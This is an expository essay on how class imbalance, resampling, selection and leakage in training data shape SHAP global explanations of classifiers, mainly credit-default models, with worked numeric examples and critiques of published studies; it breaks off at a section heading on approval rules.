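# SHAP global explanations of classifiers trained on skewed data

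## What a global SHAP summary shows, and how training data can be skewed

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and a reference prediction among the model's input features, giving each feature a signed number called its SHAP value. Analysts often pool these values across hundreds or thousands of cases to produce a global SHAP summary, which shows which features most affect the model's output and in which direction.

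A classifier is a model that uses the features of a case to estimate the probability that it belongs to some class. In credit scoring, the case is a loan applicant, the features are facts such as income and existing debt, and the class is default. The lender fits the model to old loans whose outcomes it knows, but those loans usually differ from the applicants the model will score. Few of them ended in default, all of them passed the lender's approval rule, and many may date from another phase of the economy. From such skewed data, the model can learn patterns that hold only among the old loans, and a SHAP summary will show them alongside patterns that hold everywhere. A credit officer reading the summary may trust one of these misleading patterns, or distrust a sound one because it looks odd.

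Logistic regression adds up effects on the log-odds scale, and so do most boosted classifiers, which sum the outputs of many small decision trees. If $p$ is the probability of default, the log-odds are $\log(p/(1-p))$. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50 per cent, and log-odds of −3 mean a little under 5 per cent.

### How SHAP divides one prediction

SHAP divides a model's output among its features using a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. A player can be absent from a team, but most models need a value for every feature. SHAP therefore fills in absent features with values from other cases, called the background data.

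Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the applicant and $S$ for the set of features that count as present. Then $v(S)$ is the average output of $f$ when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the rest take theirs from the background data. With no feature present, $v(\varnothing)$ is the average output over the background data. This is the base value, the reference from which SHAP values measure. With every feature present, $v$ equals $f(x)$. For a model with $M$ features, which together form the set $F$, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

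$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The formula is equivalent to switching the features one at a time from background values to the applicant's, in every possible order. Each switch changes the average output, and that change is credited to the feature just switched. A feature's SHAP value is its average credit over all the orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

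When features interact, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds only if an applicant has both high debt and a short job history, and no background case has either. For an applicant with both, whichever feature is added later gets credit for the whole 1, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over both orders.

For each applicant, the base value plus the SHAP values always equals the model's output. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They showed that only Shapley's rule combines it with two further requirements, that a missing feature gets a SHAP value of zero and that a feature's SHAP value never falls when the model changes to give that feature a larger contribution. These guarantees cover only the division of the model's output among the features, and the formula does not include whether the applicant repaid.

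$M$ features form $2^M$ sets, so exact computation soon becomes impractical for models in general as $M$ grows. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents an exact algorithm for decision trees and sums of trees that is fast enough to explain whole datasets.

### A linear model and one applicant

For a linear model the formula collapses to something one can do by hand. Let the log-odds be $f(x)=b+\sum_j\beta_j x_j$, and let $\mu_i$ be the background mean of feature $i$. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the SHAP value as

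$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

The condition is that the explainer fills in absent features independently, without regard to the values of the features that are present. Switching on feature $i$ then replaces $\mu_i$ by $x_i$ and leaves every other term alone, so the output moves by the same amount in every order. The base value is $b+\sum_j\beta_j\mu_j$. (Lundberg and Lee print it as $b$ alone, which is right only if the $\beta_j\mu_j$ sum to zero, as they do when every feature has mean zero.)

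Take an invented model with two features, the debt-to-income ratio in per cent and the number of years in the current job:

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.05 × debt ratio − 0.10 × years in job

The background cases have an average debt ratio of 20 and an average of 5 years in the job. The base value is −3.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = −2.5, which corresponds to a default probability of 7.6 per cent. One applicant has a debt ratio of 40 and 2 years in the job. The SHAP value is 0.05 × (40 − 20) = +1.0 for the debt ratio and −0.10 × (2 − 5) = +0.3 for job tenure. Together they raise the log-odds from −2.5 to −1.2, a probability of about 23 per cent. Entering the applicant's figures directly into the model also gives −1.2.

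Job tenure has a negative coefficient but a positive SHAP value here because longer tenure lowers the model's output and this applicant has less tenure than the background average. The sign of a single SHAP value therefore depends on both how the model uses the feature and how the applicant compares with the background data. If the background cases had averaged one year in the job, this applicant's SHAP value for tenure would have been −0.1 with the same model.

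### Pooling the values

For a global summary, the analyst must also choose which cases to explain, then compute and pool their SHAP values. These need not be the background cases or the training cases. In *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management*, Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues (2021) used loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lending platform. To save computing time, they condensed 20,000 training loans into 30 representative rows for the background and explained 2,000 loans from a test set of more than 100,000.

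The plainest summary averages the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the explained cases and ranks the features by the result. In the linear model this average is $|\beta_i|$ times the average distance of $x_i$ from $\mu_i$. A feature with a large coefficient can thus rank low because the explained cases hardly differ in it. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) offers a credit-card example: across 100 models of default, the credit limit came first in 96 rankings and second in the other four, while features in the middle of the table moved about from model to model. (The study summed the absolute values where others average them, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

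A beeswarm plot gives each feature a row and shows every explained case as one dot on that row, according to the *beeswarm plot* page of SHAP's documentation. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, its colour is the feature's value (usually red for high and blue for low), and dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values. By default, the plot orders features by mean absolute SHAP value, which favours broad average impact over rare but large effects.

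Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value can place a rare feature with a large effect below a common one with a small effect. Suppose a past bankruptcy adds 2 to the log-odds of default, which multiplies the odds by more than seven, and 2 per cent of borrowers have one. If the same borrowers serve as both the background data and the cases explained, the mean absolute SHAP value of bankruptcy is about 0.08. A feature that shifts every borrower's log-odds by only 0.1 ranks above it. In the beeswarm plot, the bankruptcies would still stand out as a thin tail on the right. Lundberg and colleagues found many such tails in a model of mortality, where unusual medical test results sharply raised the predicted risk for a few people, but rare effects that lowered it hardly occurred.

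The colours along a row of a beeswarm plot show the direction of a feature's effect. If red dots lie to the right and blue dots to the left, high values of the feature go with a higher predicted probability of default, and if the order is reversed, they go with a lower one. If the colours mix, the effect may be nonlinear or depend on other features. A dot's position alone does not give the direction, though published accounts often confuse the two. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, for instance, equates negative SHAP values with a negative relationship to the predicted probability of default. This is wrong because, as in the tenure example, a single coefficient can produce positive values for short tenures and negative values for long ones. Averaging the signed values does not give the direction either. In a linear model, the signed average is exactly zero for every feature if the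 explained cases are also the background cases.

### How training data can be skewed

Class imbalance means that one outcome, such as default, is much rarer than the other. Hadji Misheva and colleagues call the Lending Club data highly imbalanced, with very few charged-off loans (loans written off as a loss) compared with fully paid ones. An imbalanced sample can still be representative. If 3 per cent of all borrowers default, a representative sample will contain about 3 per cent defaulters. But the model then has few defaulters to learn from, so many equally accurate models can use the features differently. In a simulation with correlated features, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the importance order was unstable for 7 of 20 feature pairs when the classes were balanced, and for all 20 when one class was five times as common as the other. Analysts also alter the class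 mix on purpose, by dropping, repeating or synthesising cases, which makes the training sample differ from the population.

Selection determines which cases enter the data. Lending Club's file contains only loans that the platform issued, so it has no outcomes for refused applicants, who never had the chance to repay or default. Data cleaning also removes cases. Hadji Misheva and colleagues started with more than 2.2 million loans and had roughly 700,000 left after dealing with missing values. Lundberg and colleagues' mortality data came from a survey that represents a cross-section of the American population, but it shrank from 23,808 people to the 14,407 who had both follow-up records and the common health measurements. Besides shrinking a sample, selection can reverse the relation between a feature and the outcome.

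A sample may also cover the wrong years, or mix groups of borrowers in the wrong proportions. In the clearest example among these sources, Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long procedures take, then ran it on the next three years. A feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, improved the predictions at first, but it gradually became less useful and eventually made them worse, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the procedure for treating the disorder took. A default model has the same problem if it is trained on loans from a boom and used in a recession, or trained mostly on salaried borrowers and used on self-employed ones.

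In practice, these kinds of skew occur together. For example, a lender that tightens its approval rule in a recession changes the default rate, the selection of borrowers and the mix of periods in its training data.

### Population, sample, model and explanation

To identify what a SHAP summary got wrong, we need to distinguish four things. The population is everyone for whom the lender wants good predictions, such as next year's applicants, and the true relation between their features and repayment. The training sample is the set of old loans. The fitted model is the function that a learning algorithm derived from those loans, and the explanation is the SHAP summary of that function. The sample can misrepresent the population, the algorithm can miss patterns in the sample or fit noise, and the explainer can misrepresent the model.

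An explanation is faithful if it matches what the fitted model computes, whether or not the model is right. The term is common in research on language models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. It also argues that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, each with its own assumptions. Faithfulness is easier to check in a credit model with twenty features, because an analyst can change an input and watch the output.

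An explanation is data-aligned if it agrees with the relation between features and outcome in the population. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) measured this in two ways. For direction, they shift one feature of a case by a small step, hold the others fixed, and check whether the SHAP value and the true outcome change in the same direction. The score is the share of cases and steps that agree, with an allowance for negligible effects. For strength, they rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value, first for the fitted model and then for the true data-generating function, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. Both scores require the true function, which no lender has, so they used 81 simulated datasets. Average alignment was often good, but a long tail of cases had poor alignment, even where the model predicted well.

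People often mistake an explanation of a model for evidence about the world without noticing. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP or of LIME, a related method that fits a simple model around a single case. They found that 42.5 per cent of the papers presented explanations of a model as evidence about the world, though the figure fell to about 16 per cent in the leading journals. SHAP's own documentation contains the same mistake. The text accompanying its example plot, which explains a model of income, says that young people are less likely to earn over $50,000. That is probably true, but the plot supports only the statement that the model gives young people a lower probability of earning that much.

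A suspicious pattern in a SHAP summary can be both learned by the model and an artefact of the data. A learned pattern is any dependence of the model's output on a feature. A data artefact is a pattern in the training sample that comes from how the data were collected or resampled and is absent from the population. If a model learns an artefact, SHAP can correctly show that the model's output depends on it.

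The Lending Club study contains a good example of leakage, where training data include information that would not be available when the model is used, though Hadji Misheva and colleagues do not present it as one. The five leading features in the SHAP summary for their boosted-tree classifier were total payments received, loan amount, last payment amount, interest received and recoveries (money collected after the charge-off). High total payments went with a low predicted probability of default, and high recoveries with a high one. Hadji Misheva and colleagues judge the explanations to be "in line with financial logic", and in a sense they are, because a lender has nothing to recover until a loan has gone bad. But four of the five figures exist only after the lender has paid out the loan, so they are not available for a new applicant. Leakage probably accounts for much of the classifier's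 99.7 per cent accuracy on test loans, which carried the same fields. The summary very likely shows the pattern the model learned correctly, but that pattern is useless for deciding whom to lend to.

### Why a sensible look does not establish faithfulness

A pattern in a summary can look sensible or counterintuitive to someone who knows lending, and it can be faithful or unfaithful to the model. All four combinations occur:

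| | Faithful to the model | Unfaithful to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | A high debt ratio appears to raise predicted default, and the model's output does rise with it. | High income appears to lower predicted default, but the model never uses income; the explainer gave it credit for its correlation with the credit limit. |
| Counterintuitive | Past arrears appear to lower predicted default, and the model's output does fall, because the lender had approved such applicants only when it knew something reassuring that the data omit. | A high debt ratio appears to lower predicted default, because the analyst plotted the values for the class "repaid" under the heading "default". |

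Researchers have reported problems like those in the unfaithful examples. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they filled in absent features according to the correlations in the data, body mass index still received credit, and a doctor would find nothing strange in that plot. Chen and colleagues defend this way of computing SHAP values for questions about nature, where a correlated feature may carry real information, but it misrepresents what that particular model computes. Hadji Misheva and colleagues observed that the explainer for tree models returned a separate set of values for each class, one the exact opposite of the other. Picking the wrong set swaps the classes and reverses every direction in the plot.

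An explanation that looks odd doesn't settle whether something is wrong either. In the same study, LIME indicated that owning a home pushed one customer's prediction towards default, which the paper calls "somewhat contrary to conventional logic". The model may in fact treat this customer's home ownership that way, or LIME's local approximation may have been poor. Home owners in the sample may even have defaulted more often. The odd result is only a reason to investigate. An analyst who investigates only what seems odd will examine home ownership but overlook recoveries.

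Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. In their thought experiment, an explainer highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with its help, since the nicer-looking explanations mark the correct answers, but the highlights would not show how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on a prediction of reoffending.

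They also list Lundberg and Lee's paper among those that conflate the two properties. I think this criticism is only partly fair, though the paper does present SHAP's better agreement with human intuition as a merit.

In later work by Lundberg and colleagues, people explained 12 scenarios built on simple models, and their explanations agreed with SHAP's. This agreement supports Shapley's way of dividing credit among features, but it does not carry over to a credit-scoring model made of hundreds of trees. Nobody can follow such a model by eye, so a person looking at its SHAP summary can compare it only with what they already believe about borrowers.

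## How the class mix in the training set changes the model and the stability of its explanation

Lenders often balance their data before fitting a model of loan default, for example by keeping every defaulter and dropping non-defaulters at random until the two classes are the same size. In a correctly specified logistic regression, this changes only the intercept, apart from sampling error. Few credit models meet that condition, so balancing can also change how features affect the model's predictions. A model trained on few defaulters also varies from one sample to the next, whatever the class mix.

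### When only the intercept moves

Suppose a lender keeps a share $s$ of the non-defaulters, choosing them at random without regard to their features. Take all the borrowers with one particular set of features $x$. The number of defaulters among them stays the same, while the number of non-defaulters falls to $s$ times what it was. The odds of default at $x$ therefore rise by a factor of $1/s$, whatever $x$ is. On the log-odds scale this factor becomes a constant:

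$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{sample}}(x)}{1-p_{\text{sample}}(x)}=\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}+\ln\frac{1}{s}$$

If 2 per cent of borrowers default, there are 49 non-defaulters for each defaulter. Keeping one non-defaulter in 49 gives an even split and raises the log-odds of default by $\ln 49$, about 3.9, for every borrower.

A logistic regression is correctly specified if the true log-odds are a weighted sum of its features. Adding a constant to that sum changes the intercept but not the features' coefficients. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng built on this property in their 2001 work on rare events such as wars. A researcher can collect all the events and only some of the non-events, then correct the intercept. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) gives the same relation as a formula for converting probabilities inflated by resampling back into realistic ones. For a sample resampled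 from 2 to 50 per cent defaults, the formula divides the odds by 49.

The SHAP value of a feature in a linear model, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, does not contain the intercept. With the same background data, balancing therefore raises the base value by 3.9 and leaves every SHAP value on the log-odds scale where it was. (If the analyst also draws the background data from the balanced sample, the means $\mu_i$ move towards the defaulters, and the SHAP values change for that reason alone.)

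The slopes stay the same only on average over many samples. In any one sample, they depend heavily on the number of defaulters. In an invented portfolio of 10,000 loans, 200 default, and past arrears occur among 30 per cent of the defaulters and 10 per cent of the non-defaulters. In a logistic regression with arrears as the only feature, the slope is 1.35, the log of the ratio of the odds of arrears among defaulters to the odds among non-defaulters. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is roughly the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of four counts: defaulters with arrears, defaulters without, non-defaulters with arrears and non-defaulters without.

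| Training set | Defaulters | Non-defaulters | Expected slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loans | 200 | 9,800 | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| Balanced by dropping non-defaulters | 200 | 200 | 1.35 | 0.28 |
| 400 loans at the original mix | 8 | 392 | 1.35 | 0.79 |

Dropping 9,600 non-defaulters less than doubles the error. Cutting the defaulters from 200 to 8 while keeping the total at 400 loans nearly triples it. In about 6 per cent of samples with 8 defaulters, none of the 8 would have arrears, and the model would learn that arrears lower the risk.

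### Why the slopes can change too

The constant shift applies to the true log-odds. A model that cannot reproduce them can only approximate them, and the best-fitting approximation depends on the class mix.

In a hypothetical example, three equally large groups of borrowers with low, medium and high debt have default rates of 1, 1 and 10 per cent. A logistic regression that treats debt as a single number (0, 1 or 2) must fit a straight line to a relation that is flat at first and then steep. Fitted to all borrowers, the line has a slope of 1.58. Balancing the classes raises the high-debt group's share of the sample from a third to 57 per cent and lowers the best-fitting slope to 1.44. More data would not remove this modest change, because both slopes are calculated for an unlimited number of loans.

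The class mix can also change how tightly limits on complexity constrain a model. XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, does not make a split that would leave too little weight in a branch. For a classifier, each row's weight is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current prediction. Rows predicted at 2 per cent weigh about 0.02 each, so a branch needs about 51 of them to reach the default minimum of 1. At 50 per cent, it needs only four. With the same settings, XGBoost can therefore separate much smaller groups of borrowers when the training set is balanced. In logistic regression, a penalty on the slopes has more effect when the sum of these weights is smaller. With 10,000 rows, the sum is 2,500 at an even split but only 196 at 2 per cent defaults, so the same penalty pulls the slopes closer to zero in the imbalanced sample.

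Class weights multiply each defaulter's contribution to the training error without changing the data. In a correctly specified logistic regression without a penalty, a weight of 49 has the same effect as including 49 copies of each defaulter, which again changes only the intercept. In a tree, the weights also affect which splits are chosen and whether a branch meets the required minimum.

SMOTE breaks the assumption behind the constant shift because it creates synthetic defaulters between existing ones, which changes how features are distributed within the class. Liu tested whether undoing the constant shift would repair the probabilities of boosted trees trained with SMOTE, and measured the result by expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Over five datasets the error stayed about the same, at 0.090 before the correction and 0.096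 after it. On census income data it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. If SMOTE had only added a constant, subtracting it should have helped. Liu considers the distortion of the minority class a plausible explanation that still needs formal analysis.

In *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems*, Stando, Cavus and Biecek (2023) compared six balancing methods on simulated data with three features, whose slopes were 2.9, −3.7 and 1.2. They varied the imbalance through the intercept and added noise to the log-odds. For each model, they drew partial dependence curves, which show the average prediction when one feature is set to the same value in every case, across a range of values. They measured how much balancing changed the shape of each curve, ignoring vertical shifts.

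Random undersampling changed logistic regression least and XGBoost most. With the other methods, logistic regression changed more than random forests, which average the votes of many trees. This fits the arithmetic above. Undersampling and copying rows should shift a logistic regression by the same constant, whereas a tree loses detail when rows are removed but not when they are copied.

On 21 real datasets, Stando and colleagues found that every balancing method changed logistic regression markedly, and they concluded that the model is biased towards a balanced distribution. That conclusion goes too far if their curves show probabilities, as the size of the changes suggests. Suppose a feature raises the log-odds from −5 to −1, and so the probability from 0.7 to 27 per cent. If balancing adds 3.9 to all the log-odds, the same feature raises the probability from 25 to 95 per cent. The probability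 curve then has a very different shape, although the feature's effect on the log-odds is unchanged.

Other changes in the same experiments probably do mean that the models use the features differently. Near Miss, which keeps the majority cases closest to the minority, produced the largest changes and sometimes ruined the predictions. It chooses cases by their features, so the shift need not be constant. On a dataset about diseased trees, random forests had completely different curves after both Near Miss and random undersampling. That dataset has 4,839 rows, with 17.5 healthy cases for each diseased one, so undersampling left only about 420 rows for training.

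### Lung cancer records with 6,730 cases and with 82

The most detailed test of SHAP itself comes from medicine. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, used records from British general practices to predict lung cancer. They had 8,412 patients with the disease and 1,390,070 without, a rate of 0.6 per cent. After setting aside a fifth of the patients for testing, they drew eight training sets of 13,460 patients each:

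| Share with lung cancer | Cases | Non-cases per case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,730 | 1 |
| 40% | 5,384 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 4,038 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 2,692 | 4 |
| 10% | 1,346 | 9 |
| 5% | 673 | 19 |
| 1% | 135 | 99 |
| 0.6% (original) | 82 | 163 |

They trained XGBoost, a random forest and a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) on each set, without tuning. They then explained each model's predictions for the same 100 test patients and compared each patient's ten most important features with those from the same type of model trained on balanced data.

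They measured agreement between top-ten feature lists with the Jaccard index and rank agreement. The Jaccard index divides the number of features that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Rank agreement has the same denominator but counts only features in the same position in both lists. For example, the lists a, b, c, d, e and a, f, g, d, e contain seven different features, of which three match in position, so rank agreement is 3/7.

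Both measures fell with the share of cases. At the original rate, SHAP's rank agreement with the balanced model was below 10 per cent for all three model types, and LIME did no better. In a separate comparison of 100 patients with cancer and 100 without, SHAP's rank agreement was under 5 per cent in both groups. Rai and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, so the imbalance disturbed explanations of the common class as much as those of the rare class.

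Randomly shuffling the same ten features would give an average rank agreement of 10 per cent, but the measure is strict. If the top feature drops to tenth place and the other nine each move up one, rank agreement is zero, although those nine keep their order. The Jaccard index is less strict, and it also reached its lowest values at or near the original class mix.

Rai and colleagues report that every imbalanced model differed significantly from its balanced reference. This test is very easy to pass, because the reference agrees perfectly with itself and any other model will agree with it less. Comparing two balanced models trained on different patients would be more useful. If those two shared only half of their top-ten positions, much of the drop in agreement for models trained on 40 or 30 per cent cases would be ordinary variation between samples.

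The training sets are all the same size, so the number of cases falls from 6,730 to 82 as their share falls, and the experiment cannot show which of the two changes disturbed the explanations. The model in the last row of the table is also unlike the one a hospital would build at the original rate, since nobody with 6,730 cases would train on only 82. The full training data held all 6,730 cases and more than 1.1 million non-cases. A model trained on all of it would have kept the 0.6 per cent rate without the shortage of cases, and comparing it with the balanced model would have largely isolated the effect of the mix.

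For one patient, the balanced XGBoost model gave smoking a SHAP value of 0.16, and the model trained at the original rate gave it 0.05. Rai and colleagues explain that models trained on imbalanced data predict lower probabilities for the rare class, which leaves less to divide among the features. A lower intercept alone could have this effect, because adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50 per cent by 23 percentage points but a probability of 0.6 per cent by only 1. So the smaller SHAP value does not show that the second model had learned less about smoking. Smoking's drop from second to third in the ranking is better evidence that the model changed, because a ranking compares features within one model.

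Partial dependence plots of age and smoking, the two features with the best-understood effects, show more directly what the models learned. In the balanced XGBoost model, predicted risk rose steadily with age, as it does in cancer statistics. At the original rate, the curve was jagged and went up and down. XGBoost's branch minimum may have contributed, since a branch needs about 165 patients at a predicted risk of 0.6 per cent. The random forest's age curve kept its upward trend at both rates, though less distinctly, and its predicted risk remained higher for current smokers than for former ones. In the neural network, the effect of age was nearly linear at both rates, but the smoking group with the highest predicted risk changed from current smokers in the balanced network to former heavy smokers in the one trained on 82 cases. Those cases were spread over nine smoking categories, about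 nine per category on average, so a few patients could have produced the reversal.

The balanced model is the reference for these comparisons, but it is not necessarily correct. Rai and colleagues chose it because most studies balance their data in some way, and they acknowledge that it overstates the probability of cancer. Epidemiological evidence supports its age and smoking curves, but no comparable check exists for features in the middle of the ranking, such as a history of peptic ulcer. Where the two models disagree on those features, either could be closer to the pattern in the population.

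### Retraining on fresh samples

One can measure sampling variation directly by holding the class mix fixed, training the model many times on different samples, and seeing how much the explanation of the same loan varies. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, introduced this question to credit scoring with data on British residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020. They found that SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable as they made the training data more imbalanced. They found similar results on two public credit datasets.

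*Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, 2025) extended the test from random forests and XGBoost to logistic regression and neural networks, on four public credit datasets. Ballegeer and colleagues resampled the training data to eight default rates between 1 and 30 per cent, trained each model 25 times at each rate, and explained the same 300 test loans every time. Like Rai and colleagues, they kept the training set the same size throughout.

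Stability was measured separately for each loan, in two ways. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a feature's importance over the 25 models divided by its mean importance, and the results are averaged over all features. If three models give a feature importances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, its coefficient is 0.33. This measure weighs trivial features as heavily as important ones, and a trivial feature can have a huge coefficient because its mean importance is close to zero. Sequential rank agreement avoids this problem because it includes only features that reach the top ten in at least one model. Despite its name, it measures disagreement, by averaging the variance of each feature's rank over the models. A feature ranked second, third and fourth in three models has a variance of 1, and a score of zero means the rankings are identical.

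SHAP's coefficient of variation rose with imbalance in all four datasets, most sharply once defaulters made up less than 5 per cent. But in the largest dataset, which originally had 6.7 per cent defaulters, it also rose when Ballegeer and colleagues increased the rate to 25 per cent or more. The pattern was weaker for the rankings, whose disagreement did not rise steadily with imbalance in two datasets. Imbalance therefore destabilised the sizes of the SHAP values more consistently than the order of the leading features.

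Some of this increase in instability follows from the study's design. At a default rate of 30 per cent, each training set contains every available defaulter, and the 25 models differ mainly in which non-defaulters they saw. At 1 per cent, each set contains only one in thirty of the available defaulters, so two sets have hardly any defaulters in common. Training sets at this rate work out at about 7 defaulters for the smallest dataset, which has 1,000 loans, and about 250 for the largest. These conditions are realistic for a lender with few defaults, but the results do not show that a low default rate destabilises explanations when defaulters are plentiful. Ballegeer and colleagues also fitted the explainer to each new training set, so the background data changed along with the model.

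Ballegeer and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether cost-sensitive models, which account for the cost of each mistake, have less stable explanations. In these models, missing a defaulter costs 75 per cent of the loan, while turning away a good borrower costs the revenue lost, adjusted for what the lender would earn on another loan. SHAP values from the cost-sensitive models varied more at every default rate in all four datasets. The researchers suggest that the costs blur the relation between features and default because the model learns about loan size and risk together.

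Another likely reason is the training target for three of the four model types. For any one loan, the expected cost they minimise is a straight-line function of the score, so the score that minimises it is always 0 or 1. This target doesn't train a model to report a probability. It pushes scores towards 0 and 1, and a small shift in the boundary between them can change a loan's score a lot. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predictions, supports this reading. It was 0.20 for the cost-sensitive version of XGBoost and 0.26 for logistic regression and the neural network, all worse than the 0.14 from predicting the average default rate for everyone. These models therefore depart from the benign case far more than class-weighted models do, since their weights depend on the loan and not only on its outcome.

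Both stability studies concern explanations of individual loans. A global SHAP summary averages over hundreds of loans. This smooths out variation specific to individual loans, but not changes in the model that affect all loans alike, such as relying on income in one training run and on the credit limit in the next.

### Changing the mix without losing minority cases

Oversampling raises the minority class's share without discarding any data, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of the class mix. In *Interpretability of the random forest model under class imbalance*, Dube and Verster (2024) used random forests on two datasets and copied minority rows at random. In a dataset of 10,000 bank customers, they raised the share who had left the bank from 20 to 50 per cent. In a dataset of about 110,000 payments, they raised the share that were fraudulent from 1 to 15 per cent.

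The directions of the effects in the beeswarm plots mostly stayed the same. At every mix, greater age and a larger balance raised a bank customer's predicted risk of leaving, and being an active member lowered it, but the apparent effect of country changed. Some features swapped places in the ranking as the rate went from 20 to 40 per cent, but none did after that. The partial dependence curve for age kept its shape while its baseline rose from 0.12 to 0.5. This looks much like the benign case, with far less disruption than Rai and colleagues found.

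Dube and Verster also report that SHAP values became smaller overall as the data became more balanced, whereas the lung cancer patient's values became larger. Moving towards even odds should make SHAP values on the probability scale larger if only the intercept changes, so the intercept alone can't easily explain their result.

In one of their examples, the predicted probability of fraud for a single payment rose from 3.5 per cent at the original mix to 97 per cent after oversampling. Copying each fraud about 15 times should multiply the odds by about 15, which would raise the probability only to 36 per cent, so the forest must also have changed in other ways. They copied rows before splitting the data into training and test sets, which may explain the rest of the rise, because copies of one fraud could land in both sets. If this payment was a fraud, the forest may have been trained on a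 copy of it. The same flaw casts doubt on their finding that precision, the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent, rose from 17 to 69 per cent. Fraud also became more common in the test set, which is another reason to doubt that finding.

In a June 2026 study, Liu compared boosted trees trained with and without SMOTE on a German credit dataset and found a rank correlation of 0.96 between their mean absolute SHAP values. The top features, such as the status of the applicant's current account, kept their order and had roughly the same values. Liu concludes that SMOTE largely preserved what the model had learned and damaged only its probabilities.

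The dataset was an easy test, however. It has 1,000 loans, of which 300 are bad, so balancing adds only about 0.85 to the log-odds, compared with 3.9 for a portfolio with 2 per cent defaults. SMOTE also kept all the original loans. The correlation covers 48 columns, many of them indicators for single categories, and it could stay high even if a few features that matter to a lender changed places. The explainer also weighted absent features by how many training rows had gone down each branch, so each model's SHAP values were measured against its own training mix. A fairer comparison would explain both models against the same background data.

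The trees may also have learned to separate the synthetic loans from the real ones. Interpolating between a home owner and a tenant can produce an applicant with a home-ownership value of 0.4, and a tree can isolate such impossible values with two splits. Liu's calibration results are consistent with this. On the census data, undersampling to an even split raised the calibration error from 0.022 to 0.123, as expected when all the odds go up. SMOTE produced the same even split but raised the error only to 0.024. If the model could largely separate out the synthetic cases, its SHAP ranking for real cases would hardly change, but this would be little evidence about undersampling or about data without categories.

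Liu describes the SHAP comparison as an initial check on one dataset. That caveat matters because SMOTE can have opposite effects on different datasets. In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) found that SMOTE lowered a random forest's F1 score (a balance of precision and the share of frauds caught) by 2.3 points on a popular credit-card fraud dataset. On 45 other tasks, most of them simulated, it raised the score by an average of 9.2 points. Musayev did not study SHAP, but there is no reason to think that importance rankings generalize across datasets any better than F1 scores do.

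### Which differences are systematic

A difference between two models is systematic if it remains after averaging over many training samples, and noise if it changes from one sample to the next. Undersampling systematically raises the base value and, with it, the size of SHAP values on the probability scale. Both increases follow from the change in the odds and would appear even with unlimited data, so they do not mean that the model has learned a new pattern.

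The effects of a wrong functional form, a penalty or a minimum branch size are also systematic, but they change what the model learns. Their size depends on the model and its settings, so one cannot take it from a study of another dataset. Near Miss and SMOTE belong in this group because they alter which feature combinations go with default in the training data. A SHAP pattern that appears only after using either method may be a data artefact that the model has learned correctly.

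Rank swaps between features of similar importance are probably noise in most of these studies, and the jagged age curve at 82 cases is almost certainly noise. Much of the extra variation that Ballegeer and colleagues saw at default rates of 1 and 3 per cent is probably noise too. It is harder to tell whether the reversed smoking curve is noise, because Rai and colleagues describe only one model for each class mix. Repeating the training on other sets of 82 cases would show whether former heavy smokers ranked highest every time.

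The number of defaulters matters more here than the default rate. A bank with a million loans and a 2 per cent default rate has 20,000 defaulters to learn from, while a small lender with 160 loans, half of them in default, has a balanced dataset but only 80 defaulters. In the arrears example, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.02 for the bank and 0.45 for the small lender.

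## How selection into the training set can reverse a pattern

A bank with data on 20,000 defaulters can still get the direction of a feature's effect wrong, because only the applicants it approved had the chance to default. Lenders tend to accept people with an apparent weakness only if they have a strength that offsets it. If the data omit that strength, the weakness can look like a good sign.

### An approval rule that makes low income look safe

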